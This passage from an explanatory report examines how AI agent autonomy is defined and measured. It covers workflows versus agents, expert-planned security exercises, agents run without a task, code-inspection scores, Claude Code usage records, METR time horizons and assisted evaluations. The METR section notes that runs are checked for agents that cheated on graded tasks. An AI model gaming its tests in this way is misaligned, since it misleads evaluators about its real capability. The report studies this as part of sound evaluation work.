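The third argument is that an agent following someone else's plan has not shown that it can plan. An evaluation prompt may describe each step, which could leave even an agent with a shell little to decide. A successful run might then owe much to the evaluator's planning.

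Unlike the other two arguments, this one depends on how the prompt is worded. The task in the example specifies the result and forbids editing the tests. A different prompt might read: "Run the tests, open the conversion file, treat a comma before exactly three digits as a thousands separator, and run the tests again." The agent would still have to write the code, but the evaluator would already have solved the hard part. Guidance can also be in the system prompt, where readers of a test report may never see it.

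An evaluator can remove the guidance and rerun the test with the same model, tools and budget. If the agent succeeds as often as before, it did not need the plan. A lower success rate would show that the guidance helped, but not necessarily by supplying a plan, since the longer prompt also contains a fact about commas and another prompt might describe what counts as finished. Removing steps, facts and success criteria one at a time would show which of them mattered. The agent may also need a larger budget without a plan, because it has to use tokens to find one.

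Even a detailed plan leaves an agent some discretion. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that delegating an action to an autonomous agent always leaves some decisions to the agent, because it must at least monitor and adjust its actions as it carries them out.

### Workflows and agents

A model can depart from instructions in its prompt, for example when a test result shows that they are wrong, but it cannot change the order of steps in the program that calls it.

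Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which code determines the next step, from agents, in which the model does. It calls both "agentic systems", so its use of "agentic" does not imply that the model is in control.

The simplest workflow is a prompt chain, where each model call works on the output of the previous one. A program might ask a model for an outline, check the outline against certain criteria, and then ask for the full document. The model may write every word, but it cannot decide to research the subject first. A bug-repair workflow that broke the European prices would go back to the code only if its programmer had included that step.

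Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* emphasizes that agents adapt to feedback and intermediate results. The agent in the running example does this: when the European test fails on the third turn, the model decides how to respond. The harness imposes some rules, including the token limit and the automatic reply when the model doesn't call a tool. But Anthropic regards stopping conditions as a common part of agents, and neither rule determines the next command.

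Some systems are hard to classify because the code and the model both make some of the decisions. In what Anthropic calls routing, a model sorts a request into a category and code sends it to the corresponding process, so the model chooses among branches that the programmer wrote. In an orchestrator-workers system, one model breaks a task into subtasks, delegates them to other model calls and combines the results. Code fixes this overall pattern, but the model controls much of what happens within it, including what the subtasks are. Anthropic still classifies this as a workflow.

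The distinction therefore works better for individual decisions than for whole systems. An evaluator can ask whether code or the model chose the subtasks, their order, the tool calls and when to stop. The answers also show how far a plan in the prompt has replaced the model's own decisions.

### An expert's plan compared with the agent's own

Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Adversary*, tested how agents perform with different amounts of guidance. They gave five models two security exercises in an isolated copy of a company network, where the objective was to reach a protected file. The second exercise was more complex. There were three modes:

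- With an expert's plan, the agent received a fixed list of nine steps in the first exercise or ten in the second, with a check for each.
- With its own plan, the agent divided the objective into steps and wrote its own success criteria.
- With the goal only, the agent also had to work without background information from the evaluator, beyond a description of its starting point, and had to map the network itself.

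A copy of the same model judged whether each step was complete. The table shows how many steps, out of the total, each model completed in its best run in each mode.

| Model | Exercise 1: expert's plan | Exercise 1: own plan | Exercise 1: goal only | Exercise 2: expert's plan | Exercise 2: own plan | Exercise 2: goal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9/9 | 10/20 | 16/20 | 6/10 | 4/20 | 10/20 |
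| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9/9 | 19/20 | 5/20 | 6/10 | 8/20 | 7/20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9/9 | 6/13 | 2/10 | 5/10 | 2/15 | 3/16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3/9 | 5/9 | 4/11 | 4/10 | 2/11 | 3/11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1/9 | 2/10 | – | – | – | – |

Three models completed the whole first exercise with the expert's plan. In the second, all four participating models completed a larger share of steps with the plan than in either other mode. Mamun and colleagues conclude that expert plans lead to higher completion rates. The plan also saved tokens and time. In the first exercise, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 129,000 tokens in 17 minutes with the plan, but about 1.25 million tokens in 199 minutes with only the goal.

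The percentages are not directly comparable, because the agents wrote their own lists of steps in two of the modes. An agent that completes three of six steps scores 50%. If it had split each completed step in two, it would have scored six out of nine, or 67%, for the same work. So Gemini's 5/9 with its own plan does not prove that it got further than with the expert's plan, where it scored 3/9.

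Reaching the objective is a better basis for comparison. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5, given only the goal, completed 16 of 20 steps but failed the final access to the target. In another, Claude Opus 4.5, working from its own plan, completed 19 of 20 and read the protected file. It failed a step it had considered necessary, then found another way to the objective. An evaluator who required every step would have counted this run as a failure.

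The budget is also unclear. Mamun and colleagues describe 45,000 tokens of input and output as the fixed budget for a run, but in a caption they describe the same figure as a budget per call. The reported runs used between 18,500 and 1.25 million tokens, so 45,000 cannot have been a cap on whole runs.

Other features of the design make it hard to isolate the effect of planning. The expert's plan included success checks, and the goal-only mode removed background information as well as the plan. The researchers manually checked the judge's verdicts only for the runs with an expert's plan. The table shows the best of several runs, so it does not show how often an agent would succeed in a single attempt.

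The study still supports part of the third argument. Three models could carry out all nine steps when an expert had supplied them, so a test with only that mode would have provided little evidence of whether they could produce the plan. But the agent was not a workflow even with the expert's plan, because it still chose its commands and responded to errors. In one successful run, a setup step took four attempts before the judge accepted the result. A plan was also not enough by itself, since no model completed more than six of the ten steps in the second exercise. Mamun and colleagues think the main difficulty is often executing and verifying the steps reliably, not forming an abstract plan.

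### An agent with no task

If being given a goal reduces autonomy, removing the goal might increase it. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) ran six models three times each without giving them a task. The agents could store and retrieve notes and send messages to a human operator, who wrote only in reply. Each run had ten cycles. After each cycle, the harness immediately called the model again with its history, including a final note from the previous cycle.

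The agents carried out projects in seven runs, experimented on themselves in four, and developed philosophical ideas about their own nature in seven. One agent running OpenAI's o3 studied ant colonies, designed an algorithm based on them, wrote a program to test it and looked for bugs, although it could not run the program. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted its first action in the next cycle and got it wrong.

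The pattern depended heavily on the model. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy. Only Grok 4 showed all three patterns. The average number of messages to the operator ranged from 0.7 per run for o3 to 8.3 for Claude Sonnet 4. Szeider suggests that this reflects different degrees of autonomy, but the count includes both requests for direction and other conversation. Some agents treated the operator as a partner in discussing philosophy, which does not necessarily mean they relied on the operator to decide what to do.

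These agents had more freedom to choose a subject than the agent with the price library, but their prompt and tools still limited them. The prompt included the line "You have no external task and can do what you want," but it also described the agent as designed for continuous exploration and required it to choose what to explore. An agent that can only write notes and send messages can philosophize or design a program, but it cannot repair a real library.

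The operator's replies also influenced some runs. One Gemini agent asked about its purpose, and the operator explained that it was there to explore freely. When an Opus agent connected its own situation to a theorem in logic, the operator challenged the connection, and the agent moved on to scientific theories. In both cases, the agent started the exchange.

The agents in the experiment had more granted autonomy because their prompt did not specify a task. Specifying less gives an agent more freedom to choose its ends, just as the open task in the failing-test example gives it more freedom to choose the means than an instruction to replace one line. The experiment shows little about the agents' unaided capability, because without a task there is no standard for success.

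Szeider considers training data a more likely explanation for the consistent differences between models than motivational autonomy, which would mean that each model has interests of its own. Szeider used one prompt throughout, so the results cannot separate the model's tendencies from the prompt's effects. A useful follow-up would vary the prompt. If GPT-5 kept producing projects whether the prompt mentioned exploring, resting or no particular activity, the tendency would belong to the model. The prompt would explain much of the pattern if changing a single word altered it.

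Lassiter and Bent include a scale of volition, developed by Chiappetta and Mahari, that runs from "fully prompt-dependent" to sustained, self-directed agency. Its levels combine dependence on a prompt to start with dependence on instructions about what to do. The agent with the price library needs a prompt to start but can then take many steps without another, which resembles the second-highest level, where a system launches multi-step plans independently. The agent without a task depends less on instructions about what to do, but it also needs a prompt to start, and its harness restarts it after each cycle.

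### Five cases under each definition

The table applies the definitions from the previous section, along with the workflow distinction and motivational autonomy, to five cases. In the first, a model decides whether to search and writes the query, and the harness shows the results to the user and stops. The second is a workflow that runs five steps in a fixed order, unattended. The third is the agent with the price library. The fourth is an agent with 100 narrow tools, and a person approves or refuses every call. The fifth is an agent in Szeider's experiment.

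| Criterion | One call with a search tool | Fixed five-step workflow | Running example | 100 narrow tools with approvals | No task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the next step | Code, except for the search | Code | The model | The model proposes, a person approves | The model |
| Direction and oversight | Directed, and the user reads the results | Directed at every step, not overseen | Directed in its goal, not overseen | Directed in its goal, overseen at every step | Loosely directed, and the operator only replies |
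| OECD level | No-action | High | High | Low | High, but with few possible actions |
| User's role | Operator | Observer | Observer | Between operator and approver | Between consultant and observer |
| Own experience | None | Earlier outputs, in a fixed order | Results of its commands | Results of approved calls | Its notes and the operator's replies |
| Self-determination | No later state to predict | High if it repeats | Depends on the boundary | Depends on the boundary | Depends on the boundary |
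| Goals of its own | None | None | Only instrumental ones | Only instrumental ones | Chooses its subjects, but their origin is unclear |

The running example counts as autonomous in carrying out its task under every criterion based on human involvement, but it does not meet Castelfranchi's standard for complete autonomy. The workflow has the same OECD level and user role as the running example, although the model in the running example makes many more of the decisions.

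The workflow also scores high on self-determination, for the same reason as the script that alternates between two states. If it restarts after the fifth step and its state is just the current step number, it scores log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, the maximum for five states.

The agent with 100 tools may be very capable, but it cannot act without permission. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) handles such cases by giving an agent one level for its technical capability and another for its allowed autonomy. Each capability level has a maximum autonomy level, for example A3 for some AI coding tools and A4 for advanced coding agents, and an owner can choose a lower one.

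## What existing measures of autonomy measure

*Separating Capability from Permission* proposes that an agent's owner give it one level for capability and another for allowed autonomy, so the owner needs a way to measure each. Researchers have inspected agents' code and collected records of how people use agents, and both methods mostly reflect allowed autonomy. They have also tested how hard a task agents can finish alone, which measures capability. Researchers have proposed testing how much help an agent needs as well, but the result can depend on both capability and allowed autonomy.

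### Inspecting the code without running the agent

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score agents by reading their orchestration code, the part of the harness that passes text between models, tools and people. They want to measure "decision autonomy", an AI system's ability to implement decisions without human oversight. They score impact (what the agent can do and where) and oversight (how closely people can monitor and direct it). Nobody has to run the agent, so the method is cheap and the agent cannot do damage during the assessment.

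Cihon and colleagues tried the method on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, including teams of agents that send each other messages. Developers who build on AutoGen choose its settings, and a rater can turn most of these settings into scores. The setting for human input, for example, has three values. With "always", the agent seeks input from a person after every step. With "terminate", it continues until it receives a command to stop, and with "never", it does not wait for people at all. The full scheme has five attributes:

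| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host computer | Access to the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration | Fixed order of interactions | Flexible, with a limited number of rounds | No limit |
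| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about stopping | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

In a study by Cihon and colleagues, three researchers scored ten applications built on AutoGen. Eight of the ten got the highest score for actions, seven for environment, seven for human involvement and three for orchestration. None got the highest score for observability, because all of them kept at least some logs. Letta scored high on everything except observability. GPT-Academic matched Letta on actions, environment and orchestration, so it can do equally consequential things, but it always consults its user first. A single total would hide this difference, so it helps that the study reports each attribute separately.

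The raters infer from an agent's settings how freely it will act. This inference can fail even when they read the settings correctly. An agent set to "always" may continue without a person after a delay if its developer also gave it an automatic reply. An application can also contain one agent that talks to the user and several that never do, as Cihon and colleagues report for Dream Team and GraphRAG. Their scoring rules put such mixed cases in the middle, but Dream Team got the highest score for human involvement and GraphRAG the lowest.

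An application gets the highest score for orchestration if its code sets no limit on rounds, even if the model always finishes after two. Several of the applications are also platforms on which other people build agents. Their scores describe what the platform permits, and the agents built on it may have much less freedom.

The raters agreed with each other to different extents on different attributes. Cihon and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is

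*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Overall kappa was 0.64, with 0.67 for orchestration and 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions. If raters would agree on 40% of scores by chance, a kappa of 0.64 corresponds to agreement on 78% and a kappa of 0.30 to agreement on 58%. Actions were hard to score because developers can add their own tools or use a second framework, so the AutoGen settings do not list everything the agent can do. This is a serious weakness because an inspector assessing an agent's impact would mainly want to know what it can do.

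Observability is also an odd part of a measure of autonomy. If the evaluator in the failing-test example turned off the log, the agent's autonomy score would rise even though it would choose the same commands. Including observability makes sense if autonomy means freedom from oversight, but not if it means how much the agent decides.

Feng and colleagues object that code inspection cannot capture how an agent and its user interact. Two agents with identical code would get identical scores even if one model asked its user a question every few minutes and the other never did. Cihon and colleagues accept this limit and present inspection as a complement to running the agent. They also ask whether an agent that needs approval after each mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. A setting with three values is not enough to answer that question.

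Code inspection works better for listing what an agent is permitted to do. Cihon and colleagues found that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, but one application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that confines code to a container. An owner would want to know about that override before first running the agent.

### Records of how people use agents

Anthropic's February 2026 study, the source of its informal definition of autonomy, measured how people supervise agents in practice. It used records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but for customers' agents it could see only individual tool calls, which it could not reliably link into sessions.

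For Claude Code, the main measure was how long the agent works before it stops. Anthropic calls this stretch of work a turn. A turn ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user, and it may include many passes of the loop. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

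Anthropic notes that the increase was smooth, without a jump at each model release, and infers that better models cannot be the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious tasks. The inference is reasonable but not very strong, because Anthropic plotted a seven-day rolling average, which smooths out sudden changes, and because a new model's effect would also be gradual if users switched to it over time.

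Duration is a poor measure of autonomy when models differ in speed. Suppose an agent repairs a library without help, using 30 model calls that take 20 seconds each, or ten minutes in total. Anthropic has released a mode of one model that generates output 2.5 times as fast. If this shortened each call to eight seconds, the agent would make the same decisions without help in four minutes, and its turn would be 60% shorter. Splitting the work among several agents that run at the same time also shortens a turn, while a slow computer or a long series of failed attempts lengthens it. Users do not always want long turns, and 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

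The 99.9th percentile of turn length also depends on the mix of users. Suppose 1,000 of a million turns last longer than 45 minutes. If beginners then join and add another million turns, all shorter than 45 minutes, only one turn in 2,000 exceeds that length. The 99.9th percentile falls even though existing users have changed nothing. Something like this may have happened in early 2026, when the longest turns became somewhat shorter while Claude Code's user base doubled within weeks.

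Approvals are more direct evidence of granted autonomy. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 did it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

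This explanation fits both trends, but the data do not show that individual users changed in this way. The analysis of approvals covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they supervised the agent in the same way.

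The records also show when the agent leaves decisions to the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 12% of stops were requests for missing passwords or other access, so counting every question would overstate how many decisions the agent left to the user.

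For the agents its customers had built, Anthropic had Claude score 998,481 tool calls for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10. A low autonomy score meant that the agent appeared to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score that it appeared to be operating independently. Claude received no strict criteria for each number, so Anthropic recommends using the scores to compare actions and not reading much into any single value. It then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions:

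| Group of actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks of whether a system is working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Installing bug fixes in live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for a user | 3.2 | 4.4 |

The system checks resemble the nightly backup script, which runs unattended but involves almost no decisions. Yet they score much higher than installing bug fixes, which probably involves harder decisions. The scores seem to reflect the absence of people more than the difficulty of the decisions.

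A single tool call also shows little about the system around it. A customer may review the agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it, and some apparent trades may be simulations. Anthropic estimates that 73% of calls had a human in the loop, but treats this as an upper bound because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Because the sample consists of calls, an agent that edits 200 files counts 200 times as much as one that sends a single email.

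Anthropic concludes from the study that models can handle more autonomy than people give them in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". As part of its case, it compares the 99.9th percentile of turn duration, 42 minutes, with the nearly five-hour time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. But the time horizon measures how long the tasks would take a person, and a model might finish them in well under an hour. The gap could therefore exist even if users gave the model all the freedom it could use.

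### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses capability as a length of task in human working time. The paper is from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses tasks that come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a program can grade. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. It then runs each agent six times per task, without human help and with limits on tokens and time, and checks for runs in which the agent cheated. Finally, it fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time.

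Let *p* be the probability that the agent succeeds at a task and *t* the time a person needs. The odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 80% gives odds of 4. METR's original model assumes that the natural logarithm of the odds falls by the same amount, *β*, each time the task doubles in length:

*log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t*.

The number *α* is higher for more capable agents. In an invented example, an agent has these results:

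| Human time | Success rate | Odds | Logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 hours | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 8 hours | 23% | 0.3 | −1.2 |

The log-odds fall by 1.2 between two hours and eight, which is two doublings, so *β* is 0.6. The log-odds are zero at two hours, so the 50% horizon is two hours. With *t* in hours, log₂ 2 is 1, so *α* must also be 0.6. At the 80% horizon, the log-odds are about 1.39, so log₂ *t* = (0.6 − 1.39)/0.6, or about −1.3, and *t* is about 24 minutes.

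An agent whose success rate falls more steeply can have the same 50% horizon but a much longer 80% horizon. If *α* and *β* were both 1.2, the 50% horizon would still be two hours, but the 80% horizon would be 54 minutes. This second agent would be better for an owner who wants to leave it alone with one-hour tasks, but the first would be better for an owner who wants to try eight-hour tasks and can discard the failures.

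METR records whether each run passed and how long people took on the tasks. From these it infers an agent's horizon, the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks. Many readers take it to be how long an agent can act on its own, but METR rejects that reading, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), describes the horizon as an amount of serial human labor, meaning work in which each step has to wait for the one before. An agent that solves a thousand separate one-hour problems has done a one-hour task a thousand times, however long it ran.

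"Human time" also depends on who does the task. METR's testers are experts who have never seen the project before, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who maintained the price library and remembered the European prices might finish the task in five minutes, while a newcomer might need an hour. METR would count it as closer to a one-hour task.

An agent may always succeed at some tasks close to its 50% horizon and always fail at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. An owner who knew which group a job belonged to could decide whether to supervise the agent, but the owner can't tell which group it is from the horizon alone.

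The time horizon therefore measures unaided capability on one collection of tasks. It does not measure granted autonomy, because METR gives the agents it tests permission to work alone. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the same method to mathematical programming problems, similarly treats horizons as summaries of one benchmark, not constants of a model, because they depend on the human baseline, the type of task and the mix of attempts.

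### Longer tasks and the autumn 2026 re-analyses

By early 2026, the best agents could do so many of METR's tasks that their horizons were hard to estimate. The estimate depends on where an agent starts to fail, and few tasks were long enough to show this. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but this was still too few to estimate the longest horizons precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned on its own page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

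Estimates for recent models were also more sensitive to the choice of statistical method. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' horizons by less.

On November 20, 2026, METR published a larger update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling about every 3.6 months, which works out to roughly tenfold growth a year.

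The same update reports much weaker results on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent can therefore have a week-long horizon on work that a program can grade and still be bad at deciding what to work on. This matters for autonomy because an owner who gives an agent more freedom usually wants it to make more of those decisions.

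Two statistical re-analyses from autumn 2026 help show how much weight the numbers can bear. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, took METR's earlier data on 228 tasks and 26 models and questioned the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They began with a version of METR's model in which all agents share one value of *β*, because it predicted results on held-out tasks better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. They then replaced the straight line with a flexible curve *f*, also shared by all agents:

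*log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)*.

Nguyen and Fithian estimate the shape of *f* from the data, requiring only that it never decrease. The estimated curve is close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly more difficult for AI. An agent whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in the horizon estimates.

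For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement of how long a human takes and used an expert's value instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including uncertainty about the human times widened the confidence intervals of the time horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 12 hours could become about five hours or 28.

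METR averages only the successful human times when it estimates how long a task takes. If one person finishes a task in two hours, another finishes in eight and two give up after a full day, the recorded time is four hours, the geometric mean of two and eight. The task is probably harder than a typical four-hour task, so an agent that completes it should be credited with a longer one. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

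The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, all the horizons are too, and the doubling time stays the same. An error that varied with task length could change it. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should, but did not have the data to check. For now, the trend is more trustworthy than any single agent's horizon.

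Neither analysis addresses whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data on model performance in use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, Naam finds that the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These estimates are extrapolations from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, rather than METR measurements, so part of the gap may come from the conversion.

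Other evidence also suggests a gap. METR says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee. A sample of a particular company's tasks would be a better guide to what an agent can do there unsupervised than the agent's horizon.

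### Testing how much help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's autonomy by the least human involvement it needs to succeed. In what they call an assisted evaluation, a user stands by while the agent works on a set of tasks. The evaluator first chooses a success rate, *T*, that the agent must reach.

In the first round, the user does nothing. If the agent reaches *T* alone, it is at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. If it does not, the user approves or refuses actions in the next round, as at level 4. After that, the user also gives advice and preferences, as at level 3, and so on until the agent reaches *T*. The user records every contribution, and the evaluator uses the record to assign a level. Testing all five levels is resource-intensive, so they suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects and moving up or down.

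They argue for this design because a test of unaided work can make two similar agents look very different. If one agent earns money entirely alone and another fails unless a user gives a single approval, a pass-or-fail test would treat only the first as dangerous, although a careless user could give that approval in a moment.

The result depends on *T*. In an invented example, an agent attempts 50 tasks like the one with the price library. It completes 31 of them alone (62%), 36 when a user approves and refuses its actions (72%) and 43 when the user also answers questions (86%). The agent is at level 3 if *T* is 80%, level 4 if *T* is 70% and level 5 if *T* is 60%. A level from an assisted evaluation therefore means little unless the threshold and the tasks are reported with it.

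The type of help is also hard to control. Suppose the agent has three possible repairs for a bug, and its user knows which one is right. The agent can propose them one by one until the user approves, so it always succeeds without choosing the repair itself. The record would contain only approvals and refusals, which suggests level 4, even though the user supplied the answer. A user who knew less would have revealed less, so the evaluation partly measures the user's knowledge.

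Every extra round also gives the agent another chance to pass by luck. If an agent has a 20% chance of reaching *T* in any one round, and the help has no effect, its chance of reaching *T* at least once in four rounds is 59%. The evaluator could reduce this problem by running more attempts per round, but that would cost more.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, but their test assigns a level according to how much help an agent needs to succeed. A more capable model usually needs less help, so a developer could raise an agent's level from 3 to 5 by replacing its model, without changing the design. An agent whose harness blocks every action until a person approves it would fail the first round of the test, however capable it was. The assigned level therefore reflects both what the agent can do without help and how much autonomy it has been granted,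 unless the evaluator removes such restrictions first.

*HiL-Bench* counts how often agents ask a person for help, but an agent may ask for more or less help than it needs. Anthropic's internal records of Claude Code come closer to measuring how much help an agent needs because they include success. From August to December 2025, the success rate on employees' most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, employees chose their own tasks, and Claude judged both how difficult the tasks were and whether it had succeeded. The employees may also have intervened less because they trusted the agent more, rather than because it needed less help.

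An experiment can avoid some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took roughly 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

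This measures how much human time a fixed result takes, and random assignment makes it much more likely that the model caused the difference. It is still not an assisted evaluation, because people could contribute whatever they liked. The 4.4 hours were the time they spent, not necessarily the minimum the agent needed. Hours also don't show what kind of help people gave. A ten-second hint might contribute more to the outcome than an hour spent approving harmless commands.

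### How one agent can rank both high and low

Two hypothetical agents show how far the measures can diverge. The first repairs software. It has a fast, very capable model, works in a container without internet access, has a limit on rounds, and asks its user whenever it sees two reasonable repairs. The second checks all night whether a company's website is working. It has a weak model but unrestricted access to the computer, no limit on rounds, and no way to consult anyone.

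| Measure | Repair agent | Monitoring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code inspection | Low for environment, middle for orchestration | High for actions, environment, orchestration and human involvement |
| Time between stops | A few minutes | All night |
| Time horizon | Long, perhaps days | Short, perhaps minutes |
| Help needed to repair software | Little or none | The user has to do most of the work |
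| Help needed to monitor the website | None | None |

The repair agent has more unaided capability, but the monitoring agent has been granted more autonomy. Both would reach level 5 in an assisted evaluation of website monitoring, but only the repair agent would have a chance of reaching it if the evaluation used software repairs instead.

The measures can also move in opposite directions when an owner changes only one thing. Suppose the owner of the repair agent replaces its model with a faster, more capable one. The agent's time horizon rises, and it needs less help with difficult repairs. It also finishes each job sooner, so the time between stops falls, and by that measure the agent has become less autonomous. Its score from code inspection stays the same because its permissions haven't changed.

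## How the number and kind of tools matter

The number of tools an agent has is a poor guide to its action space, the set of actions it can take. Among the coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined, mini-SWE-agent has only a shell, while Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 typed tools. A typed tool has a specific function and a fixed set of inputs, such as a tool that reads a file or sends an email. A shell accepts any command, so on the same computer and with the same permissions, mini-SWE-agent can do most of what Claude Code can. The number of tools and the action space also affect an agent's results in different ways.

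### Measuring control instead of counting tools

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a way to measure how much control an agent has over its surroundings. They considered counting its possible actions, but several actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions. They asked instead how much information an agent's actions can carry about what it later observes, and called the largest possible amount empowerment:

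*empowerment = max I(A*₁*, A*₂*, …, A*ₙ *; O)*.

Here *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the agent's next *n* actions, *O* is what it observes after the last one, and *I* is mutual information in bits. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions, including at random.

If each action always has the same result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different observations the agent can bring about, so an agent that can produce eight has 3 bits. Empowerment is lower when the results depend partly on chance. If a button turns on a red or a green light at random, the agent can decide whether a light comes on but not its color, so it has only 1 bit even though there are three possible observations (red, green or no light).

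If two actions have the same effect, Klyubin and colleagues count them as one. Whether the effects are the same depends on what the agent observes. Turning a page with the left or the right hand has the same effect if the agent sees only the page, but different effects if it also feels its hands move. *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), by the same three researchers, describes empowerment as "the options available and visible to the organism".

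Their examples were animals, people and simulated creatures. The following example about an agent's tools is invented here. A folder starts empty and can hold two files, A and B. After its last action, the agent sees a list of the files. One shell command can create either file, both or neither, so the agent can bring about four different lists and has 2 bits of empowerment. The evaluator then adds a tool that creates file A. The agent now has twice as many tools, but its empowerment is still 2 bits, and would be with a hundred more tools of this kind, because the shell could already produce the list that the new tool leads to.

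| Tools | Possible lists after one action | Possible lists after two actions |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | 4 (2 bits) | 4 (2 bits) |
| Shell, "create A" | 4 (2 bits) | 4 (2 bits) |
| "Create A", "create B" | 2 (1 bit) | 3 (1.6 bits) |
| "Create A", "create B", "delete A" | 3 (1.6 bits) | 4 (2 bits) |

Without the shell, adding "delete A" to the two "create" tools lets the agent leave the folder empty, which it couldn't do before. The three narrow tools then give it as much control as the shell, but only if it has two actions. Adding a tool to the shell can also increase the agent's control if the tool reaches something the shell cannot. For example, a tool might create an entry in an online calendar that the agent can see but the shell cannot access. With two actions, the agent could then produce each of the four lists with or without the entry, which makes eight results, or 3 bits.

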